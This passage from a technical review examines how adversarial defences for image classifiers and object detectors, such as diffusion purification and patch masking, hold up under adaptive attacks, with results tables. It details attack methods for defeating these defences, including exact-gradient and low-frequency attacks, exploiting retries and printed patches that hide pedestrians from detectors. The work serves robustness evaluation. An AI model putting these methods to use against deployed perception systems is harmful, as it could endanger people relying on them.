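Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards. It needs little memory and is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim replaced it with a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in few enough steps to differentiate directly. With PGD and averaging in both cases, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% under the adjoint gradients and 46.84% under the surrogate's. The defence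 and the budget were the same, so the 27.5-point gap comes from the gradient.

Switching from adjoint to full gradients also reversed the result for SODEF, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion. Without the purifier, the classifier had a robust accuracy of 53.69%. SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% under adjoint gradients, but full gradients showed that it lowered accuracy to 49.28%, making the system easier to attack.

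In long chains, the gradient can also vanish or explode during backpropagation. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists this problem alongside memory use and randomness. Its method runs the chain forwards and backwards in segments to save memory, and adds a loss on the reconstruction.

Checkpointing code can also be wrong. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) identifies several faults in earlier implementations. A common solver library rounds the time steps internally, so code that doesn't allow for this calls the network at slightly different times on the forward and backward passes. Some purifiers compute part of their output from random numbers, which the code has to record and replay. Others use guidance, which steers the denoising towards the original input, and the earlier code left out the gradient through this path.

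The effect is easiest to see when the attack stays the same. DiffHammer, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, left 22.66% of images correctly classified on DiffPure with its original code and 10.16% with Kassis and colleagues' gradients. Both figures count an image as lost if it is misclassified in any of ten random runs, so they are not comparable with the single-run figures above.

Kassis and colleagues also argue that purification fails in principle, because the denoiser is itself a learned network and an attacker can use an exact gradient to steer what it generates at every step. This contradicts the claim by purification's supporters that a diffusion model projects every input back onto the set of natural images, where attacks can't survive. In their theorem, Kassis and colleagues describe the steering as the attacker changing the denoiser's parameters, although the trained weights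 stay fixed and only the image's path through them changes. The theorem shows what the attack optimises but doesn't bound how well the attack will do, which therefore has to be measured.

### Average over the noise

A perturbation that fools one run of a randomised purifier may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages the gradient over N runs, each with its own noise ξⱼ:

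gₙ = (1/N) · Σⱼ ∇ L(f(R(y + δₙ; ξⱼ)))

The number of runs matters because PGD uses only the sign of the average gradient. Suppose the noise in one pixel's gradient is Gaussian and typically five times as large as the true average. The sign is then right 58% of the time with a single run, 81% with an average over 20 runs, and 99% with an average over 128. Kassis and colleagues did the runs in parallel, which let them use up to 128 on CIFAR-10.

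Averaging over more samples doesn't always strengthen an attack. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes its own defence, a diffusion model retrained to remove adversarial noise, and also tests DiffPure. Under an attack with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 samples, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.83%. Doubling the samples gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%. Both differences are within the measurement error.

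Such a plateau shows that the search has converged, but not that averaging was the right objective. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that gradients from different runs can conflict, so their average may work poorly for all of them. Their attack concentrates on the runs it can fool. Kassis and colleagues reject this. They found that with correct gradients the method has no advantage over the ordinary attack, and that on GDMP, a guided relative of DiffPure, it did clearly worse when the class was decided by a vote over ten runs.

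Kassis and colleagues' own results on DiffPure are less one-sided. The ordinary attack left 44 of 256 images correctly classified in all ten runs, and DiffHammer left 26. They attribute the difference to random variation, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Under a majority vote over the ten runs, the two attacks differed by only three images. This would be expected if DiffHammer is good at finding a run that fails but no better than the ordinary attack at making most runs fail.

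### Use a substitute gradient only where it fits

Some reconstructions have no useful gradient. JPEG compression rounds its coefficients, and a mask network such as S ends in a threshold that turns scores into zeros and ones. Both operations have outputs that are constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to handle this. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass and uses a smooth substitute to compute the gradient in the backward pass.

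If v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstructed image and J is the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction, the exact gradient with respect to the input is Jᵀv. The simplest form of BPDA assumes that the reconstruction roughly returns its input, so it treats J as the identity and uses v unchanged. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) used this version against defences that compress and decompress the image. It also used a second version, which takes the gradient through a U-Net trained to imitate the defence.

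BPDA defeated the first generation of generative defences. Lee and Kim list two examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both attacked with BPDA and averaging. A defence that resampled the image with a generative model had 95% accuracy on clean images and 9% under attack. Another, which masked parts of the image and reconstructed them, fell from 94% to 15%. Räber and colleagues describe a similar history for JPEG. An early paper recommended it as an effective defence, and a later one bypassed it completely by using a differentiable version of JPEG.

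After this success, most proposals for diffusion purifiers mistakenly treated BPDA as the strongest available test. In Lee and Kim's comparison at 8/255, the middle column gives robust accuracy under BPDA, and the last column gives it under gradients taken through the defence or its shortened surrogate.

| Defence | BPDA | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP (diffusion with guidance) | 75.59% | 24.06% |
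| ADP (an earlier score-based purifier) | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO (a learned model that predicts clean pixel values) | 47.18% | 0.00% |

Replacing the reconstruction's Jacobian J with the identity works much better for a filter than for a diffusion model. If v is the loss gradient at the reconstruction's output, a small input step along v changes the loss, to first order, in proportion to vᵀJv. A Gaussian blur weakens fine detail but does not invert any pattern, so this product is never negative and the step never lowers the loss. The attack is somewhat less efficient because the blur removes some of the detail in the step.

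A diffusion purifier gives no such assurance, because its J is a product of many Jacobians, one for each denoising step, and vᵀJv can have either sign. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. When they held the noise fixed, purification shrank a cloud of inputs from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. Only a fraction of an arbitrary change gets through, and the attacker cannot learn from the identity which part. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, also describe BPDA with the identity as ineffective against diffusion purifiers.

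The identity fits inpainting worse still. In the example of the painted lens, the values under the paint have no influence on the output. Let G be the Jacobian of the fill with respect to the visible pixels. Splitting v into its visible part and its gap part gives:

exact gradient: v_visible + Gᵀ · v_gap at the visible pixels, and 0 at the masked ones

identity: v_visible at the visible pixels, and v_gap at the masked ones

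The term Gᵀ · v_gap accounts for how a change to the pedestrian's shoe alters the reconstruction of the rest of her. With the identity, the attacker loses this term and changes pixels under the paint, which the front end discards. A defender who tested an inpainting model this way could conclude that it was robust without having attacked the fill.

BPDA is still useful for the threshold in the mask network. The attacker can use the hard mask on the forward pass and replace it on the backward pass with the network's continuous scores, which rise and fall with the mask.

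### Attack the parts separately

An attack on the whole chain is in theory at least as strong as an attack on one component, but the search for it can stall, especially where a threshold or a discrete decision interrupts the gradient. Attacks on single components then serve as a check on the joint attack and a starting point for it. For the painted lens, a tester could first look for changes that make S mask the shoe, then hold the mask fixed and attack the fill, and start the joint attack from the better of the two results.

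Räber and colleagues tried an attack of this kind. Without using the classifier's loss, they searched for a perturbation that maximised the squared difference between an image and its compressed copy. The attacks that worked best overall were PGD with the defence's own gradients and BPDA with the trained U-Net, both of which target the classifier's error.

Component attacks matter more when the loop includes part of the physical world. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) defend against adversarial patches by moving the camera. At each time t, the perception network in their system, REIN-EAD, takes the new image oₜ and the belief bₜ₋₁ built from earlier images, and returns an answer and an updated belief bₜ. A policy network then uses bₜ to choose the next camera movement.

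Yang and colleagues train the policy by trial and error, so they don't need a differentiable model of the surroundings. An attacker doesn't have one either, and so can't compute a gradient from a camera movement to the next image. That leaves at least three targets: the perception network's output, the belief it passes on, and the policy, which an attacker could try to manipulate so that the camera stays at viewpoints where the patch works. Yang and colleagues write the attacker's objective as the average loss over camera positions, which is EOT with viewpoints in place of noise.

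The REIN-EAD paper reports that its defence cuts attack success by 95% across several tasks and holds up against adaptive attacks. To support that claim, a test must attack both the perception network and the policy that chooses viewpoints. If a patch is computed only to fool perception from typical viewpoints, the policy can still move to a better one, and the test may overstate the defence's robustness.

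### Check for misleading gradients

If a defence scores well because its gradients are bad, weaker attacks often outperform stronger ones. An attack with exact gradients should do at least as much damage as BPDA, and a white-box attack at least as much as a black-box one. Giving an attack more steps or samples shouldn't raise the defence's accuracy. Accuracy should approach zero as the attack budget grows, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image.

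Räber and colleagues' results pass the last of these tests. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, accuracy with JPEG in front of the classifier was 5.19% at 4/255, 0.24% at 8/255 and 0.01% at 16/255. With a learned compressor that produces realistic detail, accuracy was 39.00%, 21.10% and 6.40%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a defence harder to attack and that gradient masking doesn't explain the effect. Their attacks normally ran for only 10 steps, while Lee and Kim used 200 on DiffPure, so longer attacks could still lower the learned compressor's figures.

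MimicDiffusion's original evaluation greatly overstated its robustness. This purifier generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default. The original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient path from the input to the output, and it reported a robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the path and attacked again. Robust accuracy fell to 25.78% when 128 runs voted on the class, and to 2.73% when a single wrong run counted as a failure.

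The second figure uses a much stricter rule as well as different gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradients. But the vote should help the defender more than a single run would, and even with the vote the purifier scored 67 points below its published result.

### DiffPure's record

Every evaluation in this table used CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Where the source specifies the classifier, it is either WideResNet-28-10 (smaller) or WideResNet-70-16 (larger). The first row is the original result as Li and colleagues cite it in *ADBM*.

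| Evaluation | Gradients | An image counts as correct if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | adjoint method | one run is correct | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, larger classifier | shortened surrogate | one run is correct | 51.13% |
| Lee and Kim, smaller classifier | shortened surrogate | one run is correct | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues, *ADBM* | exact | one run is correct | 45.83% |
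| Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | exact | the vote of 10 runs is correct | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, smaller classifier | exact | all of 20 runs are correct | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | exact | all of 10 runs are correct, at every attack step | 17.19% |

Robustness is usually summarized as falling from 71.29% to 51.13% and then to 45.83%, though the last drop is probably smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues compare their 45.83% with Lee and Kim's 51.13% for the larger classifier, while Liu and Wei call it comparable to the 46.84% for the smaller one. Kassis and colleagues, using exact gradients but only 10 attack steps, measured 48.05% for a single run. Three groups have therefore measured between about 45% and 51% for a single run, and better gradients and stronger attacks account for the drop from 71%.

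The lower figures come mostly from stricter counting. This doesn't invalidate them, but it changes what they measure to how often an attacker succeeds when allowed more than one attempt.

Liu and Wei also cite a test by another group that left DiffPure with 16.8%. In this deterministic white-box setting, the attacker knows the random numbers that the purifier will use and computes the perturbation for exactly that noise. Liu and Wei give no budget, classifier or number of images for this figure, so it can't be added to the table as the next value. It is close to the 17.19% in the last row, but the attacker in that row didn't know the noise.

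The robustness is 46% if secret noise counts as a defence and 16.8% if it doesn't. Liu and Wei count only the robustness that remains when the noise is fixed. They attribute the rest to gradient masking, because randomness makes a good attack harder to find even with EOT. In their measurements, the purifier's internal noise affected its output about 170 times as much as the variation among nearby inputs did. But a real attacker doesn't know the noise, so a defender can fairly count its protection against a single attempt, provided that the system draws fresh, unpredictable numbers each time. A product that fixes its random seed to make results reproducible loses this protection.

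Even 46% is an improvement on the 0% of an undefended classifier, but adversarial training, in which engineers train the classifier itself on attacked images, does better. Under PGD at the same budget, Lee and Kim measured 66.01% for one such classifier of the smaller size. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered the classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

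### Retries and votes

Suppose that an attacked image fools each independent run of a purifier with probability 10%. A test with a single run would usually record a success for the defence. If the attacker submits the image 20 times, the probability that at least one run fails is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.878

The attacker succeeds 87.8% of the time. Even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

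The average failure rate over a test set isn't enough to calculate the risk from retries. If every image fails in 10% of runs, 12.2% of images survive 20 attempts. If a tenth of the images always fail and the others never do, the average failure rate is still 10%, but 90% of images survive. The evaluator has to purify each image many times to measure this risk, so a report with one purification per image leaves it unknown.

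How many attempts an attacker gets depends on the application. Kassis and colleagues point out that a login system can block a user after ten failures, while a spammer can try indefinitely. An attacker whose printed pattern stays in a camera's view gets retries without further effort. At 30 frames a second, a purifier that draws new noise for every frame runs 20 times in two thirds of a second. However, the frames differ, so the runs aren't exact repeats, and a tracker that combines frames could ignore a single error.

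The 17.19% in the last row of the table comes from a harsher test than ten retries. Kassis and colleagues ran ten purifications at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped as soon as one failed, so an image had to survive up to 1,000 runs. The perturbation was still changing during these runs, and the noise that caused a failure wouldn't recur in the deployed system. The figure is appropriate for an attacker with many attempts, but it overstates what an attacker with ten could do. Testing only the finished perturbation, as in the 30.86% row, is closer to ordinary retries.

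A majority vote, in which the system purifies the same input several times and returns the most common class, reduces the problem. For an image that fails in 10% of runs, the chance that more than half of 20 runs fail is less than one in a million. For an image that fails in 60% of runs, that chance is about 76%, so voting makes matters worse. Voting therefore protects images that the attacker has only slightly destabilised. In Kassis and colleagues' test, voting over ten runs raised DiffPure from 17.19% to 39.45% but required ten times the computation per decision.

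The same pattern holds on ImageNet at 4/255. With a standard convolutional classifier and DiffPure, 12.11% of images were still classified correctly when a single failure in eight runs counted as a failure, and 29.69% were under a vote.

### An attack with a different budget

The vote survives partly because ordinary attacks change each pixel almost independently of its neighbours, and random noise easily masks such changes. Kassis and colleagues designed a second attack that changes neighbouring pixels together. It adds a perturbation δ to the image and then passes the image through a series of smoothing filters. Each pixel has its own filter, and the attacker optimises the filter weights along with δ. A denoiser tends to keep the resulting smooth, low-frequency distortion because large, smooth variations are normal in photographs.

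No cap applies to individual pixels. The limit is on LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two images by the internal features of a neural network. With T for the altered image, the attacker minimises

loss(T) + c · max{LPIPS(x, T) − 0.05, 0}

Here the loss is low when the classifier is wrong, and c sets the penalty for exceeding the perceptual limit. The attack discards any result above 0.05.

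On CIFAR-10, with a vote of 128 runs, this attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 2.73% (7 of 256 images) with the smaller classifier and 3.13% (8 of 256) with the larger one. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell to zero for all three classifiers. Adversarially training the classifier behind DiffPure didn't help, and robust accuracy was only 0.78%.

Wesego and Rooshenas repeated the attack to test their own purifier, TARO. DiffPure-EDM, a version of DiffPure with a different pretrained denoiser, had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. This agrees well with the original finding, although they used 64 images in three trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 4.6% at 95% confidence.

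These numbers don't continue the series that begins at 71.29%, because a low-frequency attack works under a different limit and may change a pixel by far more than 8/255. The comparison also depends on whether an LPIPS distance of 0.05 is unnoticeable. Kassis and colleagues took that threshold from earlier work and didn't run a new study with human viewers. The result is still important for physical attacks, because someone who smears a lens or changes the lighting has no reason to stay within a per-pixel limit.

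### Attackers who don't know the purifier

All of these attacks assume that the attacker has the purifier's parameters. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested what happens without them. They computed perturbations against one purifier that used a fast, deterministic diffusion sampler, then applied them unchanged to eight other purifiers, including simple filters, JPEG and several diffusion models. At 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. They counted only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary errors don't inflate the figure.

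The attacker did know the classifier, which was the same behind every purifier, so the result shows that hiding the purifier alone gives little protection. It leaves open how well the attack would do if both models were secret. Kassis and colleagues suggest a purifier that follows private random dynamics attackers can't reproduce. For this to help, the perturbations that fool it would have to differ from those that fool public purifiers, but the eight purifiers that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested were mostly fooled by the same ones.

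## Does cutting out an adversarial patch and filling the hole hold up?

Purification works badly against patches. An attacker can set the pixels of a printed patch to any value, so noise strong enough to obscure the patch also ruins the photograph. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested DiffPure against patches covering 5% of an ImageNet photograph. After purification, the classifier got only 10.5% of the attacked images right.

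Other defences treat the patch as missing data. A locator marks the patch's pixels, and the front end replaces them before the detector runs. Most of these defences date from 2021 to 2024 and their original scores are out of date, but a 2025 benchmark retested several under the same conditions.

### How a mask error reaches the detector

Suppose a pedestrian wears a jacket with a printed patch that hides her from the detector. If the mask covers the whole patch, the attacker can influence the fill only through the mask's position and shape. If the mask misses a strip of the patch, that strip reaches the detector and also affects the fill. If the mask spreads over the rest of the pedestrian, the fill may replace her with road.

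A defence that misses the patch does nothing to stop the attack. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted how many patches each defence covered at least halfway. By this measure, Segment and Complete, a defence with a trained locator, covered none of the patches that had one natural-looking pattern. With that pattern on people's bodies, the detector's mAP was 74.3 without the defence and 74.0 with it. Their own method, PAD, covered 67% of the same patches and raised mAP to 87.8.

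Locating a patch more accurately doesn't always restore detection better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked several defences and found that NutNet restored detection best, although its masks were only average in accuracy. An overlap score gives every pixel in a mask the same weight, even though a small leftover piece of the patch may still fool the detector and a larger one may not.

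False masks can cause damage even when there is no attack. Wei and colleagues applied their defence, DIFFender, to 128 patch-free infrared images in which a detector had found the pedestrian with high confidence. After the original version of DIFFender processed the images, the detector missed the pedestrian in 54 of them (42.2%). DIFFender's diffusion model had learned mostly from visible-light photographs, and adapting it to infrared reduced the misses to nine images (7.0%). In a partial test, adapting only the filling stage helped more than adapting only the locator, so bad fills probably caused much of the damage.

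### Five ways to locate and replace a patch

**Trained segmentation.** In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a U-Net to mark patches, using 55,000 images they had attacked in advance. They then attacked the U-Net itself and trained it on the results, so it would learn to mark anything resembling a patch. Thresholding the U-Net's scores at 0.5 gives a first mask.

The second step, shape completion, assumes the patch is a square. It tries every square of an allowed size at every position and keeps those that differ from the first mask by at most a fraction γ of the square's area. The final mask is the union of these squares, and the defence paints it black. If the first mask is within γ of the true patch, the true patch is one of the squares kept, so the final mask covers it completely.

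That guarantee requires masking some area outside the patch. Suppose the first mask exactly matches a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, and γ = 0.1. A square shifted sideways by d pixels differs from the mask in 200d pixels, so the step keeps squares shifted by up to 5 pixels. The final mask then reaches 5 pixels past the patch on every side and is about a fifth larger than the patch. At γ = 0.3 the margin is 15 pixels. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can push the U-Net's error above γ.

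Jedi (2023) flags parts of the image with high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict, as they are in a noisy patch. It needs no segmenter trained on attacked images. An autoencoder then processes the flagged region. Jing and colleagues say it reconstructs the patch's shape, whereas Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) say in *DISPATCH* that it fills the region. Busy backgrounds also have high entropy, and setting the threshold for flagging requires knowing the usual entropy of clean images and of patches. Jing and colleagues had to retune the threshold for some patches.

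PAD uses no attack data and instead looks for regions that seem foreign to the image. It slides a window over the image and calculates the mutual information between each window and its neighbours, which is how much one window reveals about the next. This is usually low for a patch, which has little to do with its surroundings. PAD also recompresses the image at several JPEG qualities, because a pasted patch often has a different compression history from the rest of the image and so changes by a different amount.

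PAD averages the two maps and keeps the highest fifth of the values in every image. It then removes small specks and compares the rest with outlines from the Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation model. It blacks out each outlined region that is more than half covered. The compression cue is weaker for a printed patch because the camera records the patch and the scene together. Jing and colleagues found that mutual information works better for printed patches.

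DIFFender locates a patch by comparing two denoised versions of the image. It adds noise to the image and removes it in a single step, once with a text prompt and once with an empty one. The two results differ most inside the patch, so DIFFender repeats this three times, averages the differences, applies a threshold and slightly enlarges the resulting mask. Stable Diffusion then fills the masked area over its full series of denoising steps. Wei and colleagues replaced the prompts' words with numerical vectors tuned on eight attacked images.

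DisPatch uses a diffusion model to regenerate the whole image before deciding where the patch is. It lays a 32-by-32 checkerboard over the image, fills the white squares using the black ones as context, and then fills the black squares using the white ones. Together, the filled squares make up the regenerated image. DisPatch measures how much each pixel changed, smooths the result, and sorts the pixels into two groups with k-means clustering. The final image uses regenerated pixels for the group that changed more and original pixels for the other group.

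Ma and colleagues argue that a false mask does little harm because DisPatch replaces a clean region with similar content instead of deleting it. This is true only where the regeneration is accurate, but DisPatch selects the pixels where the regenerated image differs most from the original. If the diffusion model turns a distant pedestrian into road, the pedestrian's pixels change a lot, so DisPatch labels them as adversarial and keeps the road. The clustering also sorts pixels into two groups even when there is no patch.

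The size of the squares affects this risk. DisPatch resizes every image to 512 by 512 pixels and divides it into 32 squares per side, so each square is 16 pixels wide. A pedestrian of 20 by 40 pixels in a 1280 by 720 frame shrinks to about 8 by 28 pixels, narrower than one square and less than two squares tall. Ma and colleagues chose 32 squares per side because larger squares could hide a small object completely. With 16 per side, regenerating one test image visibly damaged a person's head and feet.

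### Does the fill add much?

DIFFender was also tested with the masked pixels set to zero instead of inpainted. Under adaptive attack with one type of patch, accuracy was 84.0% without inpainting and 88.3% with it. For a second type, it was 66.8% without and 71.9% with. Removing the patch therefore provided most of the protection, and inpainting added four or five percentage points.

When a patch is meant to create a false object, blacking it out can leave a shape that the detector reports as an object. Ma and colleagues show examples of this with Faster R-CNN and another detector, SSD, after PAD had blacked out the patch. Filling the hole with natural-looking content avoids this problem, but a black area at least shows that measurements are missing, which a later stage of a car's software could take into account.

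### Scores against patches that ignore the defence

The next table gives the scores without and with each defence, measured as mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 for detectors and as classification accuracy for DIFFender. INRIA-Person is a set of photographs of people, with 288 test images, and COCO is a large collection of everyday scenes. Ma and colleagues produced the Jedi and DisPatch figures, which are averages across the detectors YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR.

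| Defence | Model and data | Patch size | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | Faster R-CNN, COCO | 100 × 100 pixels | 49.0 → 49.0 | 14.4 → 45.0 |
| Jedi | three detectors, INRIA-Person | 20–25% of the diagonal of the person's box | 93.9 → 94.2 | 68.6 → 83.4 |
| PAD, patch in the image corner | Faster R-CNN, INRIA-Person | 100 × 100 pixels | 96.1 → 96.1 | 3.8 → 96.3 |
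| PAD, printable patch on people | Faster R-CNN, INRIA-Person | scaled to each person | 96.1 → 96.1 | 50.4 → 84.6 |
| DIFFender | Inception-v3 classifier, ImageNet | 5% of the image | 100 → 91.4 | 64.8 → 75.0 |
| DisPatch | three detectors, INRIA-Person | 20–25% of the diagonal of the person's box | 93.9 → 95.1 | 68.6 → 89.3 |

Liu and colleagues quote the 45.0 without specifying whether the attack was adaptive. Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender only on images that the classifier had got right, so clean accuracy started at 100% and the defence itself lowered it by 8.6 points.

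PAD's near-perfect recovery came when the patch sat in the corner of the image, where blacking it out removed almost nothing of interest. Patches on people's bodies were harder. Against one natural-looking pattern, PAD scored only 68.4 with Faster R-CNN and 42.0 with YOLOv5s. Segment and Complete depends even more on the type of patch. In Ma and colleagues' test, it raised the average only from 68.6 to 70.1. Its segmenter was trained on noise-like patches, which looked quite different from most of those in the test.

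DisPatch raised mAP on clean images but lowered average recall (the share of people found, averaged over several overlap thresholds) from 71.8% to 70.5%. Ma and colleagues suggest that mAP rose because the diffusion model and the detectors were all trained on COCO, so regeneration moves images closer to the detectors' training data. Images from a different camera might not get this benefit.

Zheng and colleagues tested the older defences on 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. For this comparison, they optimised the patches against the detectors alone, with full access to the detectors' parameters. Without a defence, the average precision for detecting people was 30.7.

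| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12.2 s |

NutNet uses an autoencoder to find blocks that don't look like normal image content. The lowest scores matter more for security, because an attacker will choose the patch that works best. A repair can also do more harm than the patch. YOLOv7 scored 65.1 on the attacked images without a defence and 56.5 with DIFFender.

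DisPatch was too new to be included in this comparison. Ma and colleagues report that it takes 0.32 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and that PAD takes more than a minute on the same machine. None of these defences can process a frame within 33 milliseconds, as a camera running at 30 frames a second would require. Ma and colleagues recommend DisPatch for recorded surveillance footage and acknowledge that its delay may be a problem for driving.

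Results on printed patches are mixed. The APRICOT dataset contains photographs of printed patches designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. Liu and colleagues cut the success rate of patches aimed at a particular class from 7.97% to 2.17%, and PAD cut it to 2.27%. This is a fairly weak test, because more than 90% of these attacks failed without any defence. Ma and colleagues counted false objects of any class, and found that DisPatch cut the success rate from 42.4% to 24.8%.

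They also printed a 12-inch hiding patch and attached it to a person. Indoors, the patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 99% of frames without a defence and 20% with DisPatch. In outdoor shade, the figures were 100% and 26%. Zheng and colleagues found that defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch head-on, with AP 30–50% lower than at other angles. A pedestrian walking towards a car would usually be in that range.

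### What did the adaptive attacks optimise?

A fully adaptive attack on these defences needs gradients through the locator, the fill and the detector. Published tests vary widely in how much of this chain they cover.

Liu and colleagues attacked the whole pipeline of their defence, Segment and Complete. They handled its thresholds with a straight-through estimator, a form of BPDA that skips the threshold on the backward pass. The defence fills the hole with black, which has no parameters to exploit, so the attack covered both learned parts, the locator and the detector. They report that the defence still did better than the alternatives they tested. This is good evidence for square patches in the fixed list of sizes they tested, but it doesn't show that the defence would work against a patch that looks like ordinary clothing.

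Wei and colleagues attacked several defences on ImageNet with two patch-optimisation methods, AdvP and LaVAN, using BPDA to approximate gradients. The table shows accuracy with Inception-v3.

| Defence | AdvP | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Jedi | 67.6% | 20.3% |
| Segment and Complete | 84.2% | 65.2% |
| DIFFender | 88.3% | 71.9% |

Jedi's result depends heavily on the attack. With a different classifier, Swin-S, it scored 89.1% against AdvP and 12.1% against LaVAN. Wei and colleagues suggest that Jedi's autoencoder had learned only one style of patch.

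DIFFender's lead is less certain. The attack targeted the classifier's error and used a straight-through estimator for the mask's threshold, so in principle it covered all three stages. But Wei and colleagues don't specify what replaced the inpainter on the backward pass, and they describe no averaging over its random noise (EOT). If they used the identity, the attack's gradient left out how a leftover strip of the patch would change the fill. DiffPure lost much of its reported robustness when researchers replaced approximate gradients with better ones, and nobody has reported a similar test of DIFFender. Wei and colleagues describe no adaptive attack for the infrared detectors.

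Jing and colleagues report no adaptive attack on PAD in their main paper, but the results on ordinary patches suggest one. With Faster R-CNN, PAD covered at least half of the patch in only 31% of cases for the natural-looking pattern it handled worst, even though that pattern wasn't designed to evade it. An attacker could look for patches that fool the detector and also share information with the surrounding clothes.

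For DisPatch, Ma and colleagues added a second term to the ordinary attack:

loss = L_attack + α · (average change in the patch's pixels after regeneration)

The attacker minimises the sum of two terms. The first makes the patch fool the unprotected detector, and the second makes it survive regeneration unchanged, so that the locator misses it. The attack optimises against the locator and the unprotected detector, but it never measures whether the detector fails on the image that DisPatch delivers, so it isn't a joint attack.

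This attack worked poorly. With α = 0.5, YOLOv3's mAP without the defence rose from 49.8 to 76.1, so the patch had lost much of its effect. With DisPatch, mAP rose from 90.3 to 90.8. For a natural-looking patch, it rose from 84.0 to 86.8 as α increased to 5. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the ordinary patch, so they should never do worse than someone who doesn't know it. Ma and colleagues found that the two terms worked against each other in nearly every iteration and took this as a sign of robustness, but it shows only that these two aims conflict.

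A patch could still work if regeneration turned it into something else that fools the detector, or if it spoiled the content around it. The checkerboard makes this plausible. If the diagonal of a person's box measures 260 pixels, the patch is about 52 pixels high and spans more than three squares in each direction. In each pass, about half of these squares stay visible and guide how the others are filled, so the attacker's pixels influence what replaces the patch. DisPatch uses only five denoising steps per pass, so computing gradients through the entire chain looks feasible. Ma and colleagues don't report such an attack.

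No test of these defences computed exact gradients through a locator, a learned fill and a downstream model together. In the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing patch defences. They found that defences were more resistant if they used complex or random models or relied on properties shared by all patches. As with DiffPure, some of that resistance could disappear against attacks that use more accurate gradients.

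### Certified masking

PatchCleanser, a defence for classifiers, avoids having to find the patch by covering every possible patch position in turn and comparing the classifier's predictions. Its guarantee depends on choosing the masks so that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is.

PatchCleanser first applies each mask to a separate copy of the image and classifies the copies. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority label and classifies it again with each possible second mask added in turn. If a minority label stays the same under all the second masks, PatchCleanser returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

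The guarantee covers any image whose patch-free version the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. One mask, m, hides the patch. The copy with m contains no attacker pixels, so its label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. A copy with a wrong label can't pass the second round, because adding m hides the patch and corrects the label. So the final label is correct whatever the patch contains.

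The defender has to choose in advance the largest patch size to defend against. For a patch of up to 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 2% of its area, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough. The first round takes 36 runs of the classifier, and checking whether an image qualifies for the guarantee takes another 630, one for each pair of masks. If the patch can be 64 by 64 pixels, or 8% of the image, each of the 36 masks must be about 90 by 90. Two masks of that size can hide almost a third of the image, so fewer images stay recognisable under every pair.

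ObjectSeeker applies masking to object detectors. It divides the image in many ways, masks one part at a time, and runs the detector on what remains, without needing to know the patch's shape or size. Its guarantee holds if at least one of the remaining parts has no patch pixels and the detector can still find the object there, so it fails when a patch covers too much of the image or the object. The guarantee also assumes a single patch and covers only attacks that hide objects.

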